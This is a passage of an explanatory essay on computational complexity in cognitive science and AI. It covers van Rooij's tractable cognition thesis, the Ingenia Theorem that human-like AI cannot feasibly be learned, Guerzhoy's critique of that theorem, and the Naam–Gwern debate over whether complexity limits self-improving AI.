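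The number of beliefs matters so little because much of the network can be settled in advance. Any belief that clashes with more than 20 others must be removed, since keeping it would mean removing all of those instead. Beliefs without clashes can stay. If more than 420 beliefs are still undecided, there is no solution, because 20 removals can resolve clashes only among the 20 removed beliefs and at most 20 neighbours of each. Van Rooij cites an even faster algorithm from 2001 that needs on the order of 1.28^k + kn steps for k removals and n beliefs, or only about 20,000 in this example.

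Theorists call a problem fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in at most f(k) × n^c steps, where n is the input size, k is the chosen parameter, f can be any function of k, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on k. The number of steps may grow extremely fast with k, but it grows only polynomially with n. A small k doesn't guarantee that a problem is tractable in this sense. One example is dominating set, the problem of choosing, say, 20 people in a town of 1,000 so that everyone else knows at least one of them. Theorists have strong evidence that it is not fixed-parameter tractable in the number of people chosen. The choice of parameter also matters. Vertex cover remains NP-hard even if no belief clashes with more than four others, so limiting the clashes per belief isn't enough to make it easy.

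Van Rooij's FPT-Cognition thesis requires the functions minds compute to be fixed-parameter tractable for parameters that are small in practice. She admits that "small" is undefined, but a researcher can estimate it for a given task. Some psychologists object that even polynomial time is too generous. Laura Martignon and Michael Schmitt, for example, thought a task was already too complicated for people if the number of steps grew faster than the square of the input size. Van Rooij answers that an algorithm taking 2^k + n steps can easily be faster than one taking n^2. With k = 10 and n = 1,000, it takes about 2,000 steps instead of a million.

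Van Rooij applied her approach to Thagard's theory of coherence, in which people, as far as possible, accept or reject mutually supporting claims together and accept exactly one of any two that conflict. Finding the most coherent set of judgments is NP-hard, but she found an algorithm whose running time grows as 2^c × p^3 for p claims and c conflicts. A juror weighing 100 claims with 10 conflicts would need about 10^9 steps, while checking every possible combination of judgments would mean checking about 10^30. Whether jurors face so few conflicts is an empirical question.

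Claims that a mental task is intractable have also been overstated. John Tsotsos argued around 1990 that matching a target to part of an image, without guidance about where to look, takes time exponential in the number of pixels. Paul Kube replied with an algorithm whose running time grows only in proportion to the largest brightness value times the square of the number of pixels. The problem is still NP-hard, but only because its definition allows brightness values far larger than any eye has to handle.

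The wider evidence favours the looser thesis, though not uniformly. *Tractability and the computational mind* reviews research on categorisation, the processing of meaning and social reasoning, and reports several cases in which the P-Cognition thesis fails but the fixed-parameter version holds. In one case of social reasoning, however, the tasks' computational complexity didn't match how difficult people found them.

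### Bayesian inference on simple networks

Bayesian inference also becomes tractable when a parameter is small. *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, 2011) discusses the problem of finding the most probable explanation. The reasoner must use a network of probabilities to find the combination of true and false hypotheses that is most probable given some observations. This problem is tractable on networks whose treewidth stays below a fixed limit. Treewidth measures how far a network is from being a tree, in which only one path connects any two variables.

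The simplest case is a chain. Suppose we want to infer the most probable sequence of wet and dry days over 1,000 days from a diary that mentions umbrellas, and each day's weather depends directly only on the day before. There are 2^1000 possible histories, but we can find the most probable one in a few thousand steps. We work through the days in order, keeping only the most probable history that ends in a wet day and the most probable one that ends in a dry day. We can drop the rest because the future depends on the past only through today's weather.

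The greater the treewidth, the more variables the reasoner has to consider together. For n yes-or-no variables and treewidth w, inference takes roughly n × 2^(w+1) steps. A network with 1,000 variables needs about 64,000 steps if its treewidth is 5, but about 2 × 10^18 if its treewidth is 50. Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, notes that exact inference is tractable only if there is a limit on the number of values each variable can take as well as on treewidth. Theorists measure treewidth after connecting all the direct causes of each effect to one another, so a single symptom with 50 direct causes makes the treewidth at least 50.

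Kwisthout and colleagues leave it to psychologists to show which mental abilities use networks of this kind. Perception and simple causal reasoning may be good candidates. Fodor's relevance problem is a reason to doubt that the rest do. If almost any belief can bear on any other, a network representing all of a person's knowledge could have a large treewidth. The result would then explain how particular abilities can be tractable, but not how people combine everything they know.

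### Whether shortcuts avoid the problem

Another response is that people don't solve these problems. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues argue that people rely on an "adaptive toolbox" of simple rules called fast and frugal heuristics. To guess which of two cities is larger, a person might first ask whether one is a capital, then whether one has a major football team, and answer as soon as one of these cues distinguishes the cities. This never takes more steps than there are cues.

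Gigerenzer's position is close to the tractable cognition thesis, since both hold that people can't compute intractable functions. Van Rooij argues that if a simple rule describes what people do, the theory should state the function that rule computes, which removes the problem of intractability. She objects to researchers who keep an intractable function as their account of the mind and add that people compute it with heuristics. A heuristic with no guaranteed relation to the function doesn't compute it, so the function no longer explains the behaviour.

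Bayesian psychologists often appeal to approximation, and an approximation algorithm guarantees how close its answers are to the correct ones. Kwisthout and colleagues reply that approximation doesn't make an intractable theory tractable. Finding an explanation whose probability is close to the maximum is NP-hard. So is finding one whose probability is at least a given threshold, for any threshold between 0 and 1. They don't deny that brains approximate, or that approximate programs often run fast and perform well, but they argue that such programs succeed on a subset of inputs, which a theory of the mind should specify.

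These results assume that P differs from NP, that the network can have any structure, and that the algorithm must succeed on every input. They also assume a particular meaning of "approximate". Kwisthout (2015) points out that computer scientists normally require the output's value to be within some bound of the best value, which here means finding an explanation almost as probable as the best one. But two diagnoses with probabilities of 0.31 and 0.30 could require opposite treatments, so an answer can be close in this sense and still be useless to a doctor.

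Levy (2025), in *Approximating Bayes*, examines three interpretations of what it means for a mind to approximate one computation by carrying out another. He finds problems with each, and he thinks these problems challenge one of the main reasons for adopting the Bayesian approach. Some theorists say only that people behave "as if" they computed the ideal answer. Van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues think such explanations can satisfy the tractability constraint if "as if" is interpreted suitably.

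The heuristics researchers must instead explain where the toolbox comes from. In the city example, someone has to choose the order in which to consider the cues. There are 362,880 ways to order 9 cues and about 3 × 10^32 ways to order 30, and Martignon and Schmitt showed that finding the order that makes the fewest mistakes is NP-hard. *Demons of Ecological Rationality* (Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2017) extends the argument to the whole toolbox. Selecting a set of heuristics that performs even adequately in its environment is intractable, whether the selection happens through learning, evolution or both.

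Lieder and Griffiths (2019) advocate resource-rational analysis, which builds limits on computation into the definition of rational behaviour. It aims to explain how people make good use of their limited time and mental capacity. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, argue that this proposal, like the adaptive toolbox, moves the intractability to evolution instead of removing it. They make the same criticism of massive modularity, the idea that the mind consists of many specialised parts.

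Again, the proof that selecting a toolbox is hard applies to the worst case. It rules out an efficient process that works for every possible environment, but people needed heuristics only for the environments their ancestors lived in, and evolution may have had enough time to find them. The proof also concerns finding or learning a toolbox, not using one. Someone who already has good heuristics, and a quick way to choose among them, can decide in seconds no matter how long the heuristics took to evolve. So Otworowska and colleagues' result is a problem for Gigerenzer's account of how people came to reason well, but it doesn't show that reasoning with heuristics is intractable.

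### Objections from fixed brain size and typical cases

A brain has a fixed number of cells and a person lives for a limited time, so the inputs anyone will ever face have a maximum size. Strictly speaking, complexity classes therefore don't constrain a brain any more than they constrain a lookup table.

Van Rooij grants that intractability doesn't matter if the whole input is small, but argues that for many mental tasks it isn't small enough. A rough calculation supports her. Suppose, very generously, that each of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons could test 100 combinations a second. The brain could then go through every combination of 43 yes-or-no variables in about a second. In an hour, it could do the same for 54. Massive parallelism helps little against exponential growth, and a person has far more than 54 beliefs.

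*A Note on Tractability and Artificial Intelligence* (Besold and Robere, 2013) suggests that saying people can solve a problem should mean that they can comfortably solve non-trivial instances of it, with the size depending on the problem. That seems right, but it makes the exact running time more important than the complexity class. For an input of size 50, an algorithm that takes 1.28^n steps needs about 230,000, while one that takes 2^n needs about 10^15, although both are exponential. To reject a psychological theory as intractable, a critic therefore needs some estimate of how large the inputs are and how fast the running time grows, as well as a proof of NP-hardness.

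One could also object that hard cases are rare. Van Rooij answers that if hard inputs never occurred, people would be solving a restricted problem, and the worst case of that problem would be what matters. She adds that the average case and the worst case often lead to the same conclusion. For example, blindly searching for one particular subset of n items takes up to 2^n tries, and half as many on average, which is still exponential. This example is unconvincing because it assumes that people search blindly. Better methods can be much faster on typical instances, as they are for random satisfiability problems with few constraints. Van Rooij accepts that the average case can be easier when some inputs are much more likely than others, but notes that researchers rarely know how likely each input is.

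### What the thesis implies for machines

If the thesis is correct, human-level cognition is tractable. This conclusion extends from brains to computers through the invariance thesis, the widely accepted assumption that the time a problem takes on any two realistic machines differs by at most a polynomial amount. Van Rooij applies the invariance thesis to neural networks and parallel machines as well as ordinary computers. A function that a brain computes in polynomial time should therefore take polynomial time on a computer, though it could still be much slower.

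This argument relies on two assumptions that the thesis can't establish. One is that thinking consists of computing functions. Moore doubts that this is true of the brain as a whole. The other is that the brain is a realistic machine. If it used a physical process that computers can't simulate efficiently, people could do in seconds what would take a computer exponential time. There is no good evidence of such a process, but the speed of human thought doesn't rule one out.

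Even if both assumptions hold, the thesis implies only that a fast program for human-level cognition exists. Learning or finding that program could still be infeasible. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), which van Rooij herself wrote with Guest and colleagues, grants that cognition is a form of computation and therefore that some algorithm produces human behaviour. But it claims to prove that learning such an algorithm from examples of that behaviour is intractable.

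## The claimed proof that human-like AI cannot feasibly be learned from data

Van Rooij and colleagues wrote their 2024 paper to dispute the belief that artificial general intelligence is inevitable and close. They focus on machine learning, in which a computer builds a program from examples, and conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even a substantial part of it, such as language or perception.

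### Dr. Ingenia's task

The proof concerns a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to learn a human-like program from records of what people do in different situations. Van Rooij and colleagues make the job easier for Ingenia than for any real engineer:

- The data contain no errors, bias or irrelevant detail, and Ingenia can keep collecting more. Real engineers mostly use material from the internet, often without knowing who produced it or what prompted it.
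- Ingenia can use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet.
- A suitable program certainly exists, because the data come from human minds and the proof assumes that minds compute.
- Every program that Ingenia considers may run in polynomial time, so the difficulty doesn't come from slow programs.
- Ingenia may fail most of the time, and a successful program only has to imitate people slightly better than random guessing would.

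The argument assumes ideal conditions because, if the task is infeasible even then, the real task must be at least as hard.

The formal version of the task is called AI-by-Learning. Ingenia receives a number K and a way of drawing samples from a distribution D, and has to find a program of at most K bits that expresses some algorithm A. With probability at least δ(n), the algorithm must satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

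The left side is the probability that A responds to a randomly drawn situation as a person might. On the right side, bars around a set stand for the number of things in it, so the fraction is the success rate of random guessing.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | A situation, written as a string of n bits |
| n | The length of that string, which measures how complex the situations are |
| B | The set of all possible behaviours, each written as a string of fixed length |
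| B_s | The behaviours that a person might display in situation s |
| D | The distribution that supplies pairs of situations and behaviours |
| A | The algorithm that Ingenia's program expresses |
| K | The maximum length of the program |
| ε(n) | The margin by which A must beat random guessing |
| δ(n) | The probability with which Ingenia must end up with such an algorithm |

Suppose each behaviour is a string of 10 bits, which gives 1,024 possible behaviours, and 64 of them are human-like in any given situation. Random guessing then succeeds 6.25% of the time. If situations are 1,000 bits long and the margin is 1/n, A has to succeed 6.35% of the time. If δ(n) is also 1/n, Ingenia can fail in 999 out of 1,000 attempts.

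The margin and the probability may be even smaller than this, as long as they are non-negligible, meaning at least 1/n^d for some fixed d once n is large enough. This allows an advantage of 1/n^2, which a polynomial number of tests can detect, but rules out 1/2^n, which would take exponentially many tests to detect.

### Perfect-vs-Chance

To show that AI-by-Learning is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues use a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. They admit that it is somewhat unnatural and has no special connection to human thought. The solver can draw pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit, and also receives a size limit k. The solver knows in advance that one of two cases holds:

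1. Some efficient program of at most k bits predicts y from x every time.
2. No program of at most k bits, however slow, predicts y with probability greater than 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)).

Here c can be any constant between 0 and 1. (This is the δ in the original paper, which is unrelated to the δ(n) above.) If n is 100 and c is 0.1, the best program in the second case beats a coin toss by about 10^−19.

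The solver has to say which case holds. Although perfect prediction is very different from guessing, this is hard because the solver sees only the samples and has to work out whether a good program exists among roughly 2^k candidates.

*NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022) proved that the problem is NP-hard. The complexity theorist Ko had raised the underlying question around 1990 and shown that the most common kind of proof in complexity theory couldn't settle it. Hirahara's proof gives an efficient randomised way of turning any instance of an NP problem, such as a Sudoku grid, into a distribution of pairs. The pairs fall under case 1 if the grid has a solution and case 2 if it doesn't.

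The pairs work like encrypted messages. To recover y from x, a program has to encode certain random functions, and Hirahara's main technical step is to show that no small program can encode many of them. The pairs are constructed so that a few functions are enough exactly when the original puzzle has a solution. So anyone who can tell whether some short program decrypts the messages can also tell whether the puzzle has a solution.

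### From a learner to a solver for NP problems

Suppose, for the sake of contradiction, that somebody had an efficient method for AI-by-Learning. They could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the human response to it, and set K equal to k.
2. Run the learner on samples, and stop it if it exceeds its polynomial time limit.
3. Test the program it returns on fresh samples, counting how often the prediction is right.
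4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and keep the program with the best score.
5. Answer "case 1" if that program clearly beats a coin toss, and "case 2" if it doesn't.

In case 1, a program within the size limit exists, so each run of the learner has at least a δ(n) chance of returning one that beats guessing by ε(n), and enough runs will almost certainly produce at least one that does. In case 2, no such program exists, so whatever the learner returns will do no better than chance on the fresh samples, apart from the tiny advantage that case 2 allows.

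A polynomial amount of work is enough. Suppose n is 100 and both δ(n) and ε(n) are 1/100. About 460 runs give a 99% chance of at least one success. Testing each run's program on about 215,000 fresh samples is enough to distinguish 51% accuracy from 50%, with little risk that any of the 460 programs passes by luck. The tests need around 100 million samples in total, which a computer could process quickly.

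Combining this with Hirahara's result gives a randomised algorithm for every problem in NP. It translates the Sudoku grid into a distribution, runs the learner, tests the learner's output and reads off the answer. NP would then lie inside BPP. Hardly any theorist believes this, so the supposed learner presumably can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia Theorem.

The theorem therefore depends on the assumption that NP is not contained in BPP, which is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP but just as well regarded. The critics do not dispute this assumption but argue that the theorem is about something other than human-like AI.

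### What the size limit does

Hirahara's problem is hard because of the limit K, even though K looks like a technicality. Van Rooij and colleagues explain K as the memory available for storing the program, and they note that Ingenia can always buy more.

In case 1 of Hirahara's theorem, the short program computes a function that outputs 1 if an odd number of certain positions in x contain a 1. Finding a function of this kind that fits the samples is easy. Each sample gives an equation about which positions count, and a computer can solve the equations by Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for simultaneous equations. Hirahara remarks that the hard part is deciding whether a much shorter program can express the function.

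The obvious program contains a list of n bits, one for each position in x, and a few lines of instructions. If the limit K were large enough for this program, Gaussian elimination would distinguish the two cases. It would produce an accurate program within the limit in case 1 but not in case 2, where none exists. The hard instances therefore all have a limit below roughly n bits, so the program must be shorter than the description of a single situation.

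Real AI systems are far from this limit. A description of 1,000 words takes about 50,000 bits as ordinary text. A neural network with ten million parameters of 16 bits each, which is tiny by current standards, takes 160 million bits. An engineer with that much memory could learn any of Hirahara's case 1 distributions over situations with descriptions of that length in polynomial time.

In case 2 of Hirahara's full theorem, the programs that fail include those up to n^g times the length limit, where g is 1/(log log n)^C for some unspecified constant C. For inputs of a million bits, n^g is about 25 if C is 1 and about 2 if C is 2. A learner can therefore escape the difficulty by returning a program much longer than the shortest one, but not one that is only slightly longer.

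Other results show that learning is hard without a size limit, but they rely on cryptographic assumptions, and Hirahara describes a fundamental obstacle to replacing these with NP-hardness. Hirahara and Nanashima prove in *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* that NP is hard on average exactly when it is hard on average to approximate the length of the shortest program in a related learning problem.

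The theorem doesn't imply a shortage of data either. In Hirahara's setting, the number of samples needed to settle the question is only proportional to the size limit, whereas van Rooij and colleagues write that scaling up to human-level situations would take an astronomical number of samples as well as an astronomical amount of time. If the limit is 1,000 bits, there are about 2^1001 possible programs. A program that guesses has about a 2^−1100 chance of matching 1,100 samples, so a program within the limit that matches them all is almost certainly not matching by luck, but finding that program is infeasible.

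### Why working AI systems don't change the authors' minds

Machine learning has produced systems that hold conversations, write software and describe pictures, which seems hard to reconcile with a proof that no feasible method can learn to imitate people even slightly better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that every existing system comes either from a feasible procedure or from an infeasible one that someone stopped early. They argue that neither can have solved the learning problem, because it is intractable. They infer that the resulting systems, which they call decoys, must deviate substantially from human behaviour and be wrong in exponentially many situations, however impressive they seem.

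They predict that careful tests will expose the difference. As evidence, they cite systems that looked human-like until researchers tested them more rigorously, and an analysis that attributed some apparently sudden gains in ability to the researchers' choice of metric. They say that anyone who finds an AI very human-like isn't testing it critically enough.

This makes the prediction hard to refute, since a defender can always blame a good result on a weak test. The failures are also poor evidence for the theorem, because the standard in AI-by-Learning is so low. Suppose situations are 10,000 bits long and replies are 1,000 bits long. Even if 2^500 replies were acceptable in each situation, a random reply would be acceptable only once in 2^500 tries. A chatbot that gave an acceptable reply 1% of the time would beat chance by 100 times the margin of 1/n. Current chatbots do far better than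 that on ordinary questions. They may still differ from people in important ways, but it isn't plausible that they fail the test Ingenia has to pass, at least in the situations people usually give them.

Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that engineers can't avoid the theorem by having a machine learn one ability at a time. If a machine could feasibly learn each ability and engineers could feasibly combine them, that would be a feasible way to learn human cognition, which the theorem supposedly rules out. This reasoning is valid, but it adds nothing to their case unless the theorem applies to human cognition.

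### How thinking can be easy and learning it hard

Van Rooij is also the main defender of the tractable cognition thesis. That thesis is consistent with her argument that human cognition is intractable to recreate, because performing a task can be much easier than learning to perform it, as with a good cipher. This is why van Rooij and colleagues can prove the theorem even when all of Ingenia's candidate programs run in polynomial time.

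Van Rooij and colleagues use the distinction to defend an approach to psychology in which theories of the mind must still be tractable, but scientists needn't be able to build a working copy of the mind. They oppose what they call makeism, the view that building a system with human abilities would be enough to explain those abilities. They want researchers to use computation as a source of concepts and proofs, and to explore ideas with simulations without mistaking them for minds.

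Van Rooij and Guest (2026) restate the argument for psychologists in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*. They treat the theorem as established and write that the sun will die before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. They warn against using AI systems in place of human participants, treating the systems as theories of the mind, and hoping to automate cognitive science.

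The theorem contains no estimate that could support the comparison with the sun. NP-hardness doesn't specify how long any particular instance will take to solve. To estimate a date, one would need to know how large human situations are, how fast computing time grows with their size, and whether human behaviour is among the hard cases, and the theorem doesn't establish any of these.

Some of their advice doesn't depend on the theorem. In a news item from Radboud University, Guest compares AI systems to tide tables, which people used to predict high and low water long before anyone understood the cause. Guest is right that prediction isn't explanation. But tide tables predict the tides, whereas the Ingenia Theorem is supposed to show that learned systems can't predict human behaviour even approximately. A psychologist could accept the comparison and conclude that AI will become excellent at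 predicting human behaviour without explaining it.

### Two meanings of the distribution D

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof uses the letter D for two different things. The critique appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the original paper.

Van Rooij and colleagues introduce AI-by-Learning with D as the distribution of human behaviour. In the reduction, D comes from Perfect-vs-Chance and can be any polytime-sampleable distribution, meaning any distribution from which an efficient program can draw examples. The appendix therefore requires a learner that works "regardless of the distribution", but Ingenia only needs one that works on human behaviour. Given Hirahara's encrypted pairs, such a learner might return only useless programs, even in case 1.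 The procedure would then wrongly answer "case 2", and there would be no contradiction.

Guerzhoy accepts that the proof can work if D is arbitrary. But the problem is then misnamed, because it is the general problem of learning any efficiently computable function from examples. Theorists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 that, under standard assumptions, some of these functions cannot be learned.

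To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy applies it to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to train image classifiers. Here s is a photograph and b is its label, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. The mathematics doesn't depend on the data coming from human behaviour, so the proof would equally show that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable, even though a neural network learned to do it well in 2012.

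Guerzhoy also offers a simpler task, since a defender of the proof could say that ImageNet is intractable and that the engineers succeeded anyway. The task is to sort images into dark ones, with an average brightness below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, and bright ones. A few lines of code can do this for images of any size, and learning the rule from examples is certainly tractable. Yet the proof applies equally to this task and would make learning it infeasible too, so the proof can't establish whether learning human behaviour is infeasible.

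Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling one particular satisfiability formula hard because satisfiability in general is NP-complete. Some formulas are easy, so one has to examine a given formula to show that it is hard. For example, if no constraint involves more than two variables, a polynomial-time algorithm can always find a solution or show that there isn't one.

The same point undermines the argument from Ingenia's ideal conditions. Clean data and a low standard of success make Ingenia's task easier than real engineering, but the requirement to cope with every polytime-sampleable distribution may make it much harder. Van Rooij and colleagues don't show that the task is easier overall, so the theorem doesn't give a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task.

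Van Rooij and her co-authors do not appear to have published a reply to Guerzhoy. The 2026 article by van Rooij and Guest repeats the conclusion without qualifying it.

### What a repaired proof would need

One could try to save the theorem by proving that human behaviour itself is hard to learn, but that would require a mathematical definition of "human-like". The original proof doesn't specify which behaviours belong in B_s, so it can't use any fact about them. A new reduction would have to turn every Sudoku grid into a distribution of things people actually do. Guerzhoy thinks somebody might conceivably manage this but doubts it would be easy.

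Guerzhoy argues that human behaviour is highly structured, in reply to a possible defence that it is so varied as to be almost arbitrary. Natural images have regularities at many scales, people's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and people rarely write ungrammatical strings of symbols. The restriction to polytime-sampleable distributions, which van Rooij seems to regard as significant, excludes hardly any distributions that lack this structure, since an efficient program can easily produce gibberish that no person would write.

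Another approach is to look for a part of human behaviour that is hard to learn. Van Rooij and colleagues note that people with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation, so the data might include people working through algorithms, such as encryption, that are infeasible to infer from their inputs and outputs. Guerzhoy argues that this isn't enough. People have limited working memory, so they would usually write down intermediate steps, and a learner that saw the steps might find the problem much easier. Removing the steps from the data would leave the learner in the position of someone trying to predict messages encrypted with a secret key, which is obviously impossible but not very interesting. People may also carry out only well-known algorithms, in which case the training data could include the code.

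Encryption is also a doubtful example because a person who sees a stranger encrypt a message can't predict the result either, and we don't consider that person less than human. To behave like a person in this situation, a machine would only need to pick a key and encrypt a message correctly. AI-by-Learning accepts any behaviour that a person might display, so the machine's output would count even if it didn't match what the stranger wrote.

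A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learner's built-in preferences. No learner does well on every possible problem, but a learner can do very well on problems that suit its bias. The convolutional network that succeeded on ImageNet applied the same small pattern detectors across the whole picture, which suits photographs. Guerzhoy grants that people may never find the right bias for learning general intelligence. But a proof of impossibility would have to rule out every bias, including those nobody has thought of.

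It may be impossible to prove intractability for any one fixed distribution. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that a human-like program A exists, and they let Ingenia use any method. One possible method is to ignore the data and print A. If A fits within the limit K, this method succeeds almost instantly. Nobody knows how to write such a method, but the theorem is supposed to show that no efficient method exists, not just that none is known. So if D is only the distribution of human behaviour, the technical claim of intractability contradicts the paper's own assumptions. A meaningful theorem would have to cover a large family of distributions, perhaps including all the minds and cultures that humanity might have had, and show that no single efficient method can learn every member.

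### What the theorem does establish

If NP does not lie inside BPP, no efficient method can solve AI-by-Learning for every distribution and every size limit. For any such method, there is some efficiently sampleable data that a short program predicts perfectly, but for which the method fails to find any program within the size limit that beats chance by a useful margin. Guerzhoy similarly describes the result as a proof that some polytime-sampleable functions are unlearnable under standard assumptions. The distribution that defeats a method can differ from one method to the next, so the result doesn't show that any single distribution, let alone the human one, defeats every method.

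The theorem is a good answer to anyone who thinks machine learning can extract any pattern from data if the computer is big enough. Some predictions of AGI seem to rely on this idea. Van Rooij and colleagues go further and argue that nobody can call AGI inevitable without proving both that a feasible procedure for finding it exists and that they have that procedure. This is a reasonable demand of someone who claims certainty, and Guerzhoy agrees that there is no proof of inevitability, but it is too much to ask of someone who only thinks AGI is likely. Engineers often have good reason to expect a method to work without a proof, usually because of what it has achieved on similar problems. The Ingenia Theorem gives them little reason to revise that expectation, because it doesn't distinguish the problems on which machine learning has succeeded from the ones on which it might fail.

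## The case that complexity theory sets no bar to machine intelligence

Guerzhoy's objection concerns a single theorem. Some writers go further and argue that complexity theory places no practical limit on what machines will be able to do. The best-known defence of this view, Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI*, replies to an argument about self-improving AI systems.

### An argument from diminishing returns

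In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the technologist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam argued against a "hard takeoff", in which AI systems design better and better successors until their intelligence vastly exceeds ours almost overnight. He objected that the difficulty of interesting problems grows much faster than their size. In chemistry, for example, solving the exact equations is infeasible for more than a few electrons, and even the fastest approximate methods take time that grows as the square of the system's size. By analogy, he supposed that designing a mind of intelligence N takes work proportional to N^2.

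In the original version of his essay, Naam calculated that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself. That figure, 1/√2, can't be right, because an AI that outperforms its makers should at least be able to repeat what they did. As Gwern remarks, it could also copy itself. In the updated version, Naam multiplies by √2 instead. Suppose the team has an intelligence of 1 and its AI has 2, so the AI does twice as much design work in the same time. If the work required grows with the square of the result, twice the work gives √2 times the result, so the next AI has an intelligence of 2 × 1.41 = 2.83, about 40% more than its designer. That AI builds one with 3.36, a gain of 19%, and the next gain is 9%. The values approach 4 but never reach it, so self-improvement at most doubles the intelligence of the first AI.

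If the work grows as N^k, the same reasoning gives a ceiling of 2^(k/(k−1)) times the team's intelligence. That is 4 times when k is 2 and 2,048 times when k is 1.1. Naam is right that intelligence doesn't run away in this model unless the work grows linearly, but the ceiling depends heavily on an exponent that he borrowed from chemistry.

The ceiling also depends on each generation getting the same time and hardware, which Gwern considers the model's main flaw. If each AI gets twice the resources of the one before, the sequence becomes 2, 4, 8 and continues without limit. Naam's own example of Intel fits this version better than it fits his model. Intel uses its chips to design better chips, and he observes that the doubling time stayed roughly constant. Progress continued without a takeoff or a ceiling, presumably because the industry kept adding people and money.

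None of this would make general intelligence intractable. Growth proportional to N^2 is polynomial, and Naam believes people could build digital minds with human-level reasoning. His later essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), uses data from AI companies instead of the chemical analogy, and estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also finds that growth to infinity in finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, but it describes an intermediate kind of growth that is faster than exponential and never becomes infinite.

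### Gwern's reconstruction

Gwern fills in the steps that would lead from complexity theory to the conclusion that AI won't matter much:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are NP-hard or worse.
2. Nobody can solve such tasks except at small sizes.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger instances than its rivals.
4. Solving slightly larger instances brings only slightly greater rewards.
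5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. If each AI makes little difference, all of them together make little difference.

He accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but thinks each of the first five is doubtful or false. He answers the first by arguing that hardness proofs usually concern methods that give exact answers to every possible instance, which agents rarely need. If that's right, the second premise fails too, because agents can solve large instances of the kinds they meet.

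Against the third premise, Gwern points out that complexity classes ignore the speed of the machine and the quality of the code. Two agents can face the same exponential growth even if one is a million times faster. He quotes Aaronson's point that if P differs from NP, the limitation plausibly applies to human brains as well as to computers. To defeat humanity, Aaronson writes, robots would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that evolution gave us, not a fast way to solve arbitrary NP problems. This seems to me the most important point in the debate about performing.

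It leaves open, however, how hard it would be to find or learn such heuristics.

Gwern's other replies concern the effects of AI. He argues that small advantages can bring large rewards, as when a shipping company with thin profit margins cuts its costs by 1% or 2%, and that they can accumulate. He calculates from 2016 chess ratings that the program Komodo would have beaten Magnus Carlsen at his peak in about 94% of games, and therefore in 99.8% of five-game matches if no game were drawn. In reply to the last premise, he notes that a human Go champion takes at least 15 years to train, while a Go program can be copied in moments. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, answers that running more copies mostly adds speed, and that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly. These disputes matter for how much AI will change the world, but only the first three premises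 bear on whether intelligence is tractable.

### Ways round worst-case hardness

Randomisation is the most modest way round a hardness proof. In 1999, Uwe Schöning published a random method for satisfiability with three variables per clause. It starts from a random assignment, picks a clause that fails, flips one of its three variables at random, and repeats, restarting periodically. The number of steps grows roughly as (4/3)^n for n variables. For 100 variables, that is about 3 × 10^12, compared with 10^30 for trying every assignment. The method is still exponential, and most theorists suspect that BPP equals P, so they don't expect randomisation to make NP-hard problems tractable.

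Much larger gains come from inputs that are easier than the worst case. Modern satisfiability programs guess the value of a variable, work out which other values follow, and whenever they reach a contradiction, record the guesses responsible to avoid repeating them. Planning becomes a satisfiability problem once the length of the plan is fixed. Gwern cites 2012 results from the planning researcher Jussi Rintanen, including a satellite-scheduling problem with 19.89 million variables, for which the number of possible assignments has about six million digits. Rintanen's planner found a solution without taking back a guess.

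A program can avoid a proven lower bound by using a problem's special structure. Any method that sorts n items by comparing them in pairs needs about n × log n comparisons in the worst case, which is roughly 30 billion for a billion exam papers. But if the marks are whole numbers from 0 to 100, a program can keep 101 counters and go through the papers once. Although the theorem is still true, it doesn't apply to programs that use the known range of marks.

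Approximation has been especially successful for the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities. Researchers have found the shortest tour of 85,900 locations, out of about 10^386,500 possible tours, using more than 136 years of processor time. By 2007, they had also found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. They could calculate this limit without knowing the shortest tour by solving an easier version of the problem, in which the salesman may use fractions of roads. The shortest solution to that version can't be longer than the shortest real tour, so it provides a lower limit on the real tour's length.

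An engineer can also change the problem. Gwern gives the example of a warehouse robot that navigates worse than a person. The owner can put barcodes on the floor, so the robot no longer needs to solve the hard vision problem.

Finally, Gwern argues that faster machines and better code can let an agent double the size of its inputs or multiply it by ten. This is true of some problems but not others. If a program takes 1.05^n steps on an input of size n, a million-fold speed-up adds about 283 to the n it can handle in the same time, but if it takes 2^n steps, the gain is only about 20. So this reply works well when running time grows gently, but poorly against the steep exponential growth that pessimists have in mind.

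### What AlphaFold solved

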